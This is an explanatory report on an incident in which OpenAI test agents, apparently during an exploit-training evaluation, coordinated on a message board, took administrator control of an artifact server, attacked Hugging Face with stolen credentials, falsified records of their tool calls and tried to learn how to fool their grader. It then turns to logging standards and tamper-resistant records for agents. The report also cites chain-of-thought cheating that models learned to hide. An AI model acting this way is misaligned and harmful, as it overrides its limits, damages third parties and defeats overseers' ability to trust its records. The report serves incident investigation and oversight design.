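On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents crashed Artifactory. OpenAI investigated, found that agents had taken administrator control of it, and switched to a new copy on 6 July. The company told METR that the switch had erased all earlier messages on the board. The investigators saw one transcript from before the switch and no board activity from 26 June to 6 July. They had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing from that period.

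OpenAI's own report complicates this account by stating that staff took the old server offline on 5 July and "preserved its storage". Both statements can be true if the new server started empty and OpenAI kept the old one's contents elsewhere. OpenAI's timeline also describes agents' messages from May and June, so the company had some record of them, either in the stored copy or in transcripts. Neither report establishes whether the old board survived in storage. If it did, the early messages were never lost, and their apparent loss reflects limits on what OpenAI disclosed rather than damage from the repair.

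The repairs after 19 July may have destroyed other traces. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the surrounding systems and their storage. OpenAI reports that it preserved files the agents had left on an outside service, but does not mention copying its own machines before wiping them.

#### Losses caused by company decisions

The investigators could not question the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not test explanations in the most direct way, by putting the model back in the same situation, changing one thing and seeing whether it still joined the attack. OpenAI had an obvious safety reason to restrict access to a model that had just helped break into another company. But it has kept the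 model in restricted storage, so it could still allow such experiments under tight controls.

OpenAI also limited what the public could read. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed them to publish 30. It removed other details for the same reason, including some background on how the research model was trained and used. The investigators paraphrased some of the other passages. They marked the paraphrases and used a second mark where they were unsure what the agent had meant. Readers of a paraphrase can't judge ambiguous wording for themselves and have to rely on the investigators' interpretation.

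All this evidence stayed on OpenAI's premises, so the investigators could not consult it while writing. They describe one agent that appeared to agree when others pressed it to sacrifice its own task for an experiment. They could not say whether it then sacrificed the task, because they added the account after they had left and the AI-written analysis they were working from was unclear on this point.

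### AI agents as readers

The investigators had six days to go through the whole set of transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Three million tokens is very roughly two million words, which would take a person more than 130 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

AI agents did most of the reading. They searched the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, traced the messages and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators checked samples by hand, but METR says they had to defer substantially to the agents. For three of the 12 searches, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from the final data.

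Some of the mistakes were simple. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Others suggest a bias in favour of the agents under investigation. In one case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description. The Sol agent that summarised the episode failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to review the episode, replied that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

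The investigators did not notice Sol lying to them, but they could not rule it out because they were not confident they would have noticed. Using a model from another developer would have reduced this worry, although OpenAI might not have wanted to send unreleased transcripts to a competitor. METR thought human readers would have made fewer errors, but they could not have covered the material nearly as quickly.

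The existence of the message board and the wording of its messages are well established because people read many of the entries directly. The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack and the finding on their motives are less certain because they rely on Sol's classifications. To study motive, a Sol agent labelled 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour. It judged that about 60% mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not have time to inspect these labels carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

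### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI and the investigators both published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report is shorter, at 37 pages to the investigators' 91 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but it covers a longer period, from April to 20 July. It also discusses the company's own conduct, which the investigators had agreed not to assess.

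OpenAI disclosed that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route through the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Press coverage focused on this decision, including Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says that after the crash on 4 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages, and testing resumed on 7 July. The company concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

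The investigators' report does not mention the 27 June alert, which fell within the agreed dates but outside the seven questions. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing it, but METR and Redwood did not check its account. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and had no mandate to confirm it. OpenAI did hire CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, as one of the experts assisting its lawyers.

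OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. To test the claim, an outsider would need the transcripts, the monitoring system, and some idea of how many false alarms the system produces.

The two reports disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI presents the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. The investigators told Forlini that the agents could already generate the answer to any task by then, and that they attacked mainly to learn how to fool the grader. If the investigators are right, protecting the answers better would do little to deter agents that can already generate them.

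OpenAI and METR also seem to disagree about the logs. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it, and believed these were the real transcripts and not copies the agents could edit. Perhaps OpenAI's graders and monitors use a more reliable log. If so, comparing that log with the transcripts would have been the best available test for falsification, but the investigators do not report having had such a log. OpenAI may instead have meant something narrower, such as attempts to delete entries afterwards, which METR also never saw succeed. Outsiders cannot tell from the two documents which explanation is correct.

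OpenAI published much less raw evidence. Forlini pointed out that its report contains no code and omits both the prompt that researchers gave the agents and the striking messages between agents that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference earlier in August. Hugging Face's account, published on 29 July, was slightly shorter but included code and evidence from its systems. The investigators saw enough to say that the agents were instructed to use only one specified flaw in each task, but they did not reproduce the prompt either.

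### Was it a good precedent?

METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation and described OpenAI as very forthcoming. The record of the three visits supports much of this. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth during a busy period. When a test showed that OpenAI's first set of transcripts was inadequate, the company repeated the test, confirmed the result on a larger sample and supplied a better set. It also raised the investigators' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Platformer, a technology newsletter, observed that OpenAI was not obliged to publish this much detail.

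Critics objected to the terms. One argued that OpenAI had demanded extremely restrictive conditions and then taken full credit for having an independent investigation. This critic wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes, has to an airline's records. If companies would not agree to this, the critic said, lawmakers should consider requiring it for incidents above a set level of severity.

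The critics' strongest objection is about scope. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, helped choose the questions and excluded its own decisions, so nobody independent has reported on why its staff let the test continue in June. The redactions seem to have done less harm, since METR says they concealed nothing important beyond what it notes in its report. But that statement applies only to the material the investigators saw, which did not include the messages from before 6 July or the transcripts from after 13 July.

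METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it did not want to give developers a reason to keep outsiders away from the next serious incident. It says this influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. No threat from OpenAI was needed, because the investigators relied on the company for access. Both return visits took place because OpenAI offered them, and without the second the investigators would have had to publish from transcripts that covered about 30% of the activity.

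## Deciding what an AI system must record

OpenAI's transcripts of the Hugging Face attack did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. A legal duty only to keep logs would not have prevented this, because OpenAI did keep logs. To help outsiders, a rule must specify which events are logged, which facts each entry contains and how precise those facts must be. Under the current draft standards, the company that supplies each system makes most of these choices.

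### The draft European standard

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically, but it leaves most of the detail to technical standards. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) is drafting the logging standard, prEN 18229-1, with CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. The draft came out in May 2026 as Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. An agent that pays a furniture importer's invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so its supplier could ignore the standard, but the payment to Marlow Timber still illustrates how the rules work.

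The draft places the main duties on the provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name. A software firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model is the provider of that tool.

An event is any change of state or circumstances over time, including an expected change that does not happen, such as a manager's approval that never arrives. Including missing changes is useful because software usually logs things that happen and has to be programmed to notice an absence. The draft's own examples of events are changes in sensor readings and other inputs, accuracy, computing load, security status and data quality. Tool calls are not among them, though the definition is broad enough to include them.

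The draft defines traceability as the ability to trace an AI system and its history. For the AI Act's logging rule, it adds a more specific test. The logs must let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough of how the system was functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The invoice agent could pass both checks and still have paid the wrong account, because its intended purpose is to pay suppliers. The test also fits internal models badly. For example, the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no marketed version to compare it with.

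The provider then decides how much traceability the system needs. It identifies hazardous situations, in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a possible source of harm, and checks the characteristics of each situation against a table of extra requirements. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must keep logs until it is possible to identify and attribute the harm. This could matter for a recruitment system that wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant, because the pattern might take years to emerge.

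"Harm" here means injury to health or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only when it can lead to one of those, so the loss of £4,800 would not qualify by itself.

The draft groups the events to log by what they are for:

- analysing hazardous situations
- spotting a possible "substantial modification", an unplanned change after release that affects the system's legal compliance or its intended purpose
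- helping the provider to monitor the system after release
- helping the deployer to monitor it in use

For the importer, a switch to a new model might belong in the second group, and a sudden rise in payments to new accounts might belong in the last.

The law sets a fixed list of what remote biometric identification systems must record, such as those that match the faces of passers-by against a watchlist. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, gives the required items: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An examiner of such a system knows beforehand what the log should contain and can notice if something is missing. For other systems, the examiner first has to find out what the provider decided to log.

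### The international standard beneath it

The European draft relies on an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of its technical content. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes this as a deliberate division of labour, with the international standard supplying the technical specification and the European one connecting it to the AI Act. The European draft also builds on a separate draft on risk management, so the choice of what to log depends partly on that document.

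CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the version of the international standard that went to a vote in November 2025, describes a log entry as typically combining details about the entry with the data recorded. It lists five possible components: a time, a source, a type of event, the data itself and a severity level. An entry reading "10:14:07, payment tool, success, 212 ms, severity low" would include all five but omit the account number.

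That version sorts the triggers for logging into ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The triggers include users' requests and their outcomes, so the payment would probably produce an entry of some kind. But the information VDE lists as required is mostly about faults, such as error codes, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps, and a payment to a fraudster that goes through without a fault generates none of these.

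The wording also matters, because in standards "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under the November 2025 text, entries *should* carry a time and, where feasible, *should* appear in the order the events happened. Entries *shall* be traceable to one another, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. A company could therefore argue that transcripts like OpenAI's, which don't give a time for each action, comply.

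Outsiders may gain more from the documentation rules, because an auditor with the provider's documents can challenge an omission without first discovering it. The provider must explain and justify its criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which of those to log. It must also justify the precision of its timestamps and any limits it sets for privacy or storage reasons, and specify what the system does if the log runs out of memory.

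Both standards were still drafts in summer 2026. Smith reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft stage. The text at that stage may differ from the November version. The European standard was open for comments until 20 August, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), and its listed publication date is 30 May 2027. That would be about six months before the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems take effect.

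In those six months the European Commission would have to check that the standard reflects the law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard that passes this review and appears in the EU's Official Journal gives a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirements. To save time, European AI standards can now skip their final vote if the consultation stage ends in approval. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that any comments are then held for the next version. If the logging standard takes this route, weaknesses raised in the 2026 comments will remain in the first edition.

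### Records designed for agents

Proposals specific to AI agents recommend recording more. Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of record by asking which records could confirm or rule out each possible cause of an incident.

Activity logs cover every input and output of the model and of each part of its scaffolding, which is the code that assembles the model's prompts, filters its outputs and passes on its tool calls. If a filter failed to block a suspicious invoice, the model's log alone might not show the failure.

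System documentation covers the model's version, its settings and a log of changes to training and scaffolding. These records can explain faults that no single conversation would reveal. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the problem.

Tool information covers each tool's version, the instructions the agent received for using it, how the agent got access, and any errors. How the agent got access matters because the entries for its later actions might be identical whether it used a customer's password or created its own account.

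Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default. Incident reports could contain redacted extracts, with the full logs available to investigators on request.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, gives similar advice to companies that build agents. It recommends logging inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. It also recommends reasoning traces that show how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

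Regulators are reportedly converging on audit trails complete enough to reconstruct an agent's chain of decisions. The European draft's traceability test is less demanding, since a provider can verify a system's version and purpose without knowing why the system chose one account over another.

### One payment, field by field

None of these documents prescribes exactly what to record for a tool call. The table below shows a possible record for the third call in the invoice example, the payment. In this example, the invoice gave an account ending in 6604, but the accounting system had one ending in 2291.

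| Field | Entry | Question it answers | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run and call | Run 7731, call 3 | Which task did this belong to? | The link to the invoice and the supplier look-up |
| Time | Sent 10:14:07.312 UTC, answered 10:14:07.524 | What happened first? | Proof that the look-up came before the payment |
| Model version and settings | Model 4.2, build 0331, temperature 0.7 | Which model chose this? | A fair re-run, since a newer model may act differently |
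| Prompt version | Payment instructions, version 17 | What rules did the agent have? | Proof that the £5,000 limit was in its instructions |
| Agent | Invoice agent 02, started by no other agent | Which agent acted, and who delegated the task? | The ability to tell this agent from others on the same account |
| User | Employee 118 | On whose behalf? | The person who can explain the request |
| Permission | May pay approved suppliers up to £5,000 | What could the agent do? | The difference between a bad choice and a breach of limits |
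| Tool | Bank payments, version 3.1 | What carried out the call? | The right documentation for reading the result |
| Arguments | Marlow Timber, £4,800, account ending 6604 | What exactly did the agent request? | The destination of the money |
| Sources | Invoice file 5520; supplier record ending 2291 | What information did it have? | Evidence of the mismatch |
| Result | "Accepted", bank reference 90417 | What did the bank reply? | The means of finding the payment in the bank's ledger |
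| Approval | None required: below £5,000 | Did a person authorise it? | The difference between no approval and no record of one |
| Reasoning summary | "Invoice gives new bank details. Using the latest." | How did the model explain its choice? | A lead on the cause |

With this record, an investigator could establish within minutes that the agent had both account numbers, stayed within its permissions and did not need approval. The importer might then decide that its rules were at fault because they limited the amount but not changes of account.

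The prompt version can be needed to explain an incident, as it was in May 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot, Grok, began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues recount that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions to direct its answers on a political topic. Logs of users' questions and Grok's answers would have shown the behaviour but not the reason for it.

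The agent and user need separate fields because either could have made a payment. Bengio and colleagues want a record of which agent did what, for whom and with what authorisation, and they favour agents that identify themselves as agents instead of borrowing a user's identity. Keeping such a record gets harder when agents create short-lived helpers. A field for the delegating agent might have kept the Hugging Face investigators from mistaking the agent name "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project.

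### Behaviour that nobody expected

Both draft standards select events by risk. The international draft requires the provider to consider risk when deciding which events to detect, which of those are relevant and which relevant ones to log. An event can be excluded at any of these steps. Suppose the invoice agent's provider names two hazards, duplicate payments and payments above the limit. The software would log each blocked duplicate and each request for approval. It would not log the Marlow Timber mismatch, because a change of bank details is not one of the named hazards.

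Selecting what to record by risk makes sense because a log of everything can make the few entries that matter hard to find. This works well for known dangers, but the agents' message board in the Hugging Face attack was much harder to foresee. OpenAI's complete transcripts included it. A log limited to foreseen hazards might have contained an alert about heavy traffic, but not the agents' messages.

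The European draft includes a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. The international draft says this is necessary because developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and the answer can change later. Reassessment is more helpful for repeat incidents than for the first of a kind. The international draft also suggests logging more often during a cyberattack, which works only if someone recognises the attack in time. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents about six days after the attack had ended.

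With a fixed minimum, the log would depend less on the provider's foresight and its willingness to record things that might embarrass it. The rules for biometric identification already set such a minimum. For agents, the obvious minimum is every tool call, with its arguments, result and identifiers, regardless of the risk analysis. The Marlow Timber record would then exist even if nobody had thought of invoice fraud. The provider could still use the risk analysis to decide where to add screenshots or details of a tool's state.

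### What logged reasoning can show

The same payment could result from different errors. Under the scheme Ezell and colleagues propose, an agent that did not notice the two account numbers failed at observation. If it noticed them but took the new one for a routine update, it failed at understanding. If it recognised a likely fraud and paid anyway, it failed at decision-making. The arguments and result would be identical in all three cases, so only the agent's reasoning could distinguish them.

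Sometimes the reasoning is very revealing, as it was in the Hugging Face attack. Ezell and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), in which an OpenAI agent plainly stated in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat on an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code.

Written reasoning does not always match what drove an action. Baker and colleagues found that strongly penalising a model for thoughts about cheating can teach it to hide those thoughts and keep cheating. An investigator therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model before deciding how far to trust a chain of thought that shows no sign of cheating. The log of training changes that Ezell and colleagues recommend could provide this information if it recorded whether training had penalised the reasoning text.

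The Hugging Face attack gives two more reasons for caution. OpenAI and the outside investigators disagreed about the motive even though they had access to the agents' reasoning. If agents will falsify records of their tool calls to fool an expected reader, they could also adapt their reasoning for the same purpose.

The logged reasoning "Invoice gives new bank details. Using the latest" could reflect an honest mistake or a hidden sentence in the invoice that told the agent to ignore the supplier record. An investigator could test the hidden sentence's effect by re-running the task 50 times with it and 50 times without it. If the agent paid the new account 45 times with the sentence and twice without it, the sentence almost certainly affected the payment, regardless of the logged reasoning. Re-running the task requires the other fields of the record, so logged reasoning cannot replace them.

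The same difficulty applies to rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information, two items that Bengio and colleagues want in the reasoning trace. Software can log a rejected plan only if the model wrote it down. Such a record is valuable evidence because a line like "Could ask the employee to confirm, but the request was clear" would show that the agent had considered a safer course. Software can also store what the agent read and what it wrote about that material, but the investigator has to infer how the material influenced the agent.

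The provider of an AI system may not have the model's reasoning. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) examines recruitment systems built on another company's model. The provider of such a system is responsible for its compliance, but may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. If the developer supplies only summaries of the reasoning, the provider could not comply with a law that requires it to log the full text. The developer would have to take on that duty or share the text with the provider.

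### The cost of recording everything

Plain text takes up little space. A run of three million tokens is about 12 megabytes at four characters per token, so 1,300 such runs would fit on a phone. Images are much larger. A web-browsing agent that saves a half-megabyte screenshot at each of 200 steps produces 100 megabytes of images per run, or 100 terabytes for a million runs.

Careless design can also make the logged text longer than necessary. An agent's software typically sends the model the whole history of the task at each step. If each of 200 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the complete history is 400,000 tokens long, but a log that stores the full input at every step contains about 40 million, a hundred times as many. Storing each addition once, with a reference to what came before, preserves the same information.

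Other drawbacks are harder to solve through engineering. According to the international draft, logging adds complexity and can slow a system down. Bengio and colleagues note that full logs also become targets for attackers. The company therefore has to protect each extra field it records.

Someone then has to read the logs, and METR had to leave this work largely to AI agents. Consistent fields make the work much quicker. Finding payments where the account number differs from the one in the supplier record takes seconds if each number has its own field, but may take days if the numbers appear in long passages of text.

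Some readers need much less. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's proposal for an action ledger, which would let users check what an agent did without approving each step. The importer's employee would have needed only one line: "Paid Marlow Timber £4,800 to account ending 6604; account on file ends 2291." The employee could have questioned the payment that morning, six weeks before the supplier wrote to complain.

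## Recording an agent's actions at the tool interface

The payment record in the previous section is only as reliable as the software that writes it. That is usually the agent software, or scaffolding, around the model. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 frameworks for building such software and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software itself. (AI models from two companies did the judging, and nobody checked this particular finding by hand.)

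Records can have gaps even when nobody is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects them, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the calls nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the saved records lacked calls that the model had made, with no sign of the gap.

To pay a supplier, an agent must send the bank an exact instruction, even if its written reasoning is misleading or its software keeps a bad log. A gateway, a program that outgoing tool calls must pass through, can record that instruction without relying on the agent's account.

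### One payment, four records

Suppose the furniture importer adds a gateway between its agent and its bank. The model outputs a request to pay £4,800 to the account ending 6604. The agent software turns that request into a bank instruction, the gateway records the instruction and forwards it, and the bank moves the money.

| Record keeper | What its record can show | What it can't show | Who could alter it |
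|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | What the model received and asked for | Whether the instruction went out | Developer |
| Agent software | Each step, as the software reported it | Anything the software left out or misreported | Importer, and the agent if it can write to the log |
| Gateway | The exact instruction, its time, the credentials used and the reply | Why the agent asked, or what it did by other routes | Whoever runs the gateway |
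| Bank | Whether the money moved, and where | Whether an agent or a person used the credentials | Bank |

Differences between these records help locate the fault. If the developer's copy shows an account number ending in 2291 and the gateway's shows one ending in 6604, the number changed between the model and the gateway, and the agent software is the most likely cause.

A gateway run by the importer's IT department is independent of the agent but not of the importer. An outsider who distrusts the importer would need the bank's record or the developer's. If a developer holds all four records, as it might for an internal agent, an outsider would have to run the gateway or hold a copy of its entries.

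### What a second record catches

Dai and colleagues measured how much a second record helps. They had coding agents carry out 14 small tasks and kept a ledger, outside the agent software, of everything that passed between the software and the model, every program the agents started and every file they changed. They then removed, rewrote or invented one item in copies of the agent software's own records.

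Without the ledger, the best AI examiner caught about half of the changes in 115 altered records, and the majority verdict of a human panel caught 37%. In a test whose rules the researchers had fixed beforehand, a mechanical comparison with the ledger caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

The ledger had to cover both sides of the agent software. SWE-agent's refused calls never reached a tool, so a gateway alone would have missed them. The researchers also made the agent software change a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it, so the log of model traffic also contained the false result. But the ledger had separately recorded the test program's exit code, which indicates success or failure, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs with a failure to hide.

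These tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and the main tests assumed that whoever ran the ledger was honest. As a partial check on that person, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 model calls, and every copy was identical to the ledger's.

### Testing the claim that every action is logged

An importer might tell its customers that it logs every external action its agent takes. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A more specific claim might read: "Every payment that invoice agent 02 sent to the bank in March has an entry in the agent's log, with its amount, destination account and call identifier."

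The auditor then matches the log in both directions against an independent record in which every relevant action must appear. Tracing entries from the log to the independent record tests whether the logged actions happened, and tracing them from the record back to the log tests whether the log is complete. Financial auditors check a company's books in a similar way.

Zhao allows three verdicts on the claim that an agent logged every payment it made. A single unlogged payment contradicts the claim. The claim is supported only if the auditor has evidence that an independent record captured every payment, and each payment has a log entry. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

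The third verdict keeps auditors from accusing a firm of a violation just because records were lost. In one of Zhao's invented examples, a firm's policy requires a person to approve each email with an attachment before the firm's agent sends it outside the firm. One email has no surviving approval, but the firm lost that hour's approval log in a storage migration. The email may have been approved, so the auditor leaves that question open and reports the lost log as a separate failing.

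### A month of payments

Suppose the agent's log for March shows 100 payments and the gateway's log shows 103, and 98 of them match on call identifier, amount and account. Two payments then appear only in the agent's log, and five appear only in the gateway's. The totals differ by only three, although there are seven mismatches. If the agent's log had also contained three invented payments, the totals would have been equal.

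| Mismatch | Innocent explanations | Worrying explanations | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in the log only | The call failed before reaching the gateway; the gateway lost an entry | The agent software logged a payment that never happened; the payment went out by another route | Bank's ledger |
| Five at the gateway only | The software retried after a slow reply and logged one attempt; an employee used the same account | The software dropped entries; the agent acted outside its logged path | Gateway's record of which program sent each instruction |

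Some unmatched entries in the log and at the gateway may record the same payment. If the software garbled two identifiers, the log's two unmatched payments could be among the gateway's five, leaving only three to explain.

One of those five would be enough to contradict the importer's claim, but only if the auditor can show that the agent sent it. If the agent shares an account with employees, the gateway's entry may not show which of them did. Even if all five had innocent explanations, the claim would not be established, because the agent could have made a payment that never reached the gateway. Zhao proves that no reliable rule can return the verdict "supported" if an unlogged action could have happened without changing any independent record.

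A standard statistical method can estimate how many actions both records missed, but it assumes that the two records miss actions independently. If all seven mismatches are real payments, the estimate is 2 × 5 ÷ 98, or about 0.1 payments. The assumption fails if the agent logs into the bank's website with an employee's password, because it then bypasses both the log and the gateway. The estimate would stay at 0.1 however often this happened. The bank's statement would reveal such payments, but many other actions, such as copying a file to an outside server, leave no equivalent statement that the importer could obtain.

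The best remedy is to close network routes that bypass the logging program. In the 84 runs with fixed rules, Dai and colleagues let the agents reach the network only through that program, and no outside connection got around it. The gateway also has to be secure against the agent, because a log on a server that the agent controls is no longer independent of the agent. OpenAI's agents, for example, took administrator control of Artifactory, their route to the internet.

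### What a standard would fix

A standard for the tool interface would first need versioned descriptions of tools. Suppose a payment tool takes amounts in pounds in version 3.1 and in pence in version 3.2. A logged amount of 4800 then means £4,800 or £48, and an investigator without the version can't tell which. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a log format for coding agents that separates the model a user requested from the model that actually ran. Even their format makes the tool's version optional. (Both work at JFrog, a company that sells software-development tools.)

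Each entry also has to contain enough detail to reconstruct the action. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish coverage, whether an action appears in the record at all, from fidelity, whether the record has the necessary fields. A log that notes a database query but omits its terms has good coverage and poor fidelity. The AI Identity Management System has a similar weakness. It is a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. Zhao points out that the draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not arguments such as an email's recipient.

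The agent needs an identity separate from its user's. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group, requires this. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, by someone who worked on the IETF draft, argues that the necessary methods already exist, because companies have long issued identifiers and credentials to other kinds of software. The remaining work is mostly to combine those methods for agents.

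Approvals need an independent record too. If an employee approves a payment by clicking "allow" in the agent's own chat window, the agent software creates the evidence of that approval. Zhao would have a separate server issue the permission and tie it to the payment's exact details. The employee could still approve a batch of payments at once if the permission listed each account and amount.

A shared identifier has to follow each call from the model's request to the bank's reference number. If retries reuse that identifier, they aren't counted twice. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a system in which a repeated request carries the same key as the first attempt, so the system returns the stored answer and creates no second entry. The identifier can also extend to the final product. Kainan and Hershman point out that coding tools already keep transcripts, but these often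 don't record which code change the agent produced.

The agent should not have permission to write to the independent log. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, found that four popular personal agents controlled file access at the same privilege level as they processed incoming text. An attacker who takes over the text processing through a malicious email might therefore also reach the files, including any logs. The restriction matters even without an attacker, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own tool calls.

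Finally, records must be linked across agents and companies. Suppose the importer's agent asks a freight company's agent to book a lorry, and that agent calls a haulier's booking system. The haulier's log may name only the freight company's agent. Tallam warns that existing authorization systems typically reduce such a chain to its most recent caller, which hides whose authority the last agent was using. The IETF draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) proposes linking records from the user, the agent and the outside service, but it is an individual's submission and not an agreed standard.

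### How agent software logs today

Common protocols leave most of the recording of an agent's actions to the companies that use them. The widely used Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends logging tool calls but does not require it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions rather than just retrieve information.

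OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many companies use to monitor software, has experimental conventions for generative AI. As of late 2025, they gave each tool execution its own entry, with the tool's name and a call identifier, but left out arguments and results unless the operator chose to include them. That default protects private data, but it produces the kind of record that Nian and colleagues criticise, with good coverage and poor fidelity.

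Gateways and permission systems can also lose entries. Open Policy Agent, a common program for deciding which requests to allow, holds its decision logs in memory before sending them on, and discards the oldest when that memory fills. Shaw also cites a gateway for language models whose first audit queue silently lost data in real use. An auditor who compares an agent's log with a record that has missing entries will find mismatches that the agent did not cause.

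### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for a possible demonstration project. The centre proposed linking each agent's actions to its own identity and tracking where its prompts and data came from. It also asked the public how agents could log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to tie those actions to a person's authorization.

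The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that companies that answered a separate NIST request agreed that NIST's digital-identity guidelines were the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the paper's authors based partly on the responses, warns that people often give agents their own passwords, which makes it hard to establish who did what. It also warns that users who are constantly asked for approval learn to click "allow" without reading.

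The planned project would help a company like the importer more than an outsider examining a developer. It covers agents inside organisations that control both the agents and the systems they use, and initially excludes external agents from untrusted sources. It is also at an early stage. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), lists a summary of comments and invites more feedback. The promised practical guide for organisations would not oblige anyone to keep a record.

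### Cost, delay and sensitive data

A gateway that writes each record before letting an action proceed slows the agent down. Shaw measured the slowdown on a laptop, using a system that gives each customer organisation its own log. At light load, writing the record took about 45% of the server's time for each decision. One customer could typically get 58.5 decisions a second with 99% of answers arriving within half a second, though the figure ranged from 19 to 64 across five trials. Even 19 a second is about 1.6 million a day, far more than a business such as a furniture importer needs. A company running thousands of busy agents could reach the limit, but dividing the work among several logs helps. Four customers together completed about three times as many decisions as one.

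Letting an action proceed before writing its record is faster but riskier. When Shaw used a setting that confirmed records before they were safely on disk, database crashes lost the records of seven decisions that the system had already returned. The remaining log still passed its integrity check. With the safer setting, Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault over 70 runs, and the log contained every decision that the system had returned.

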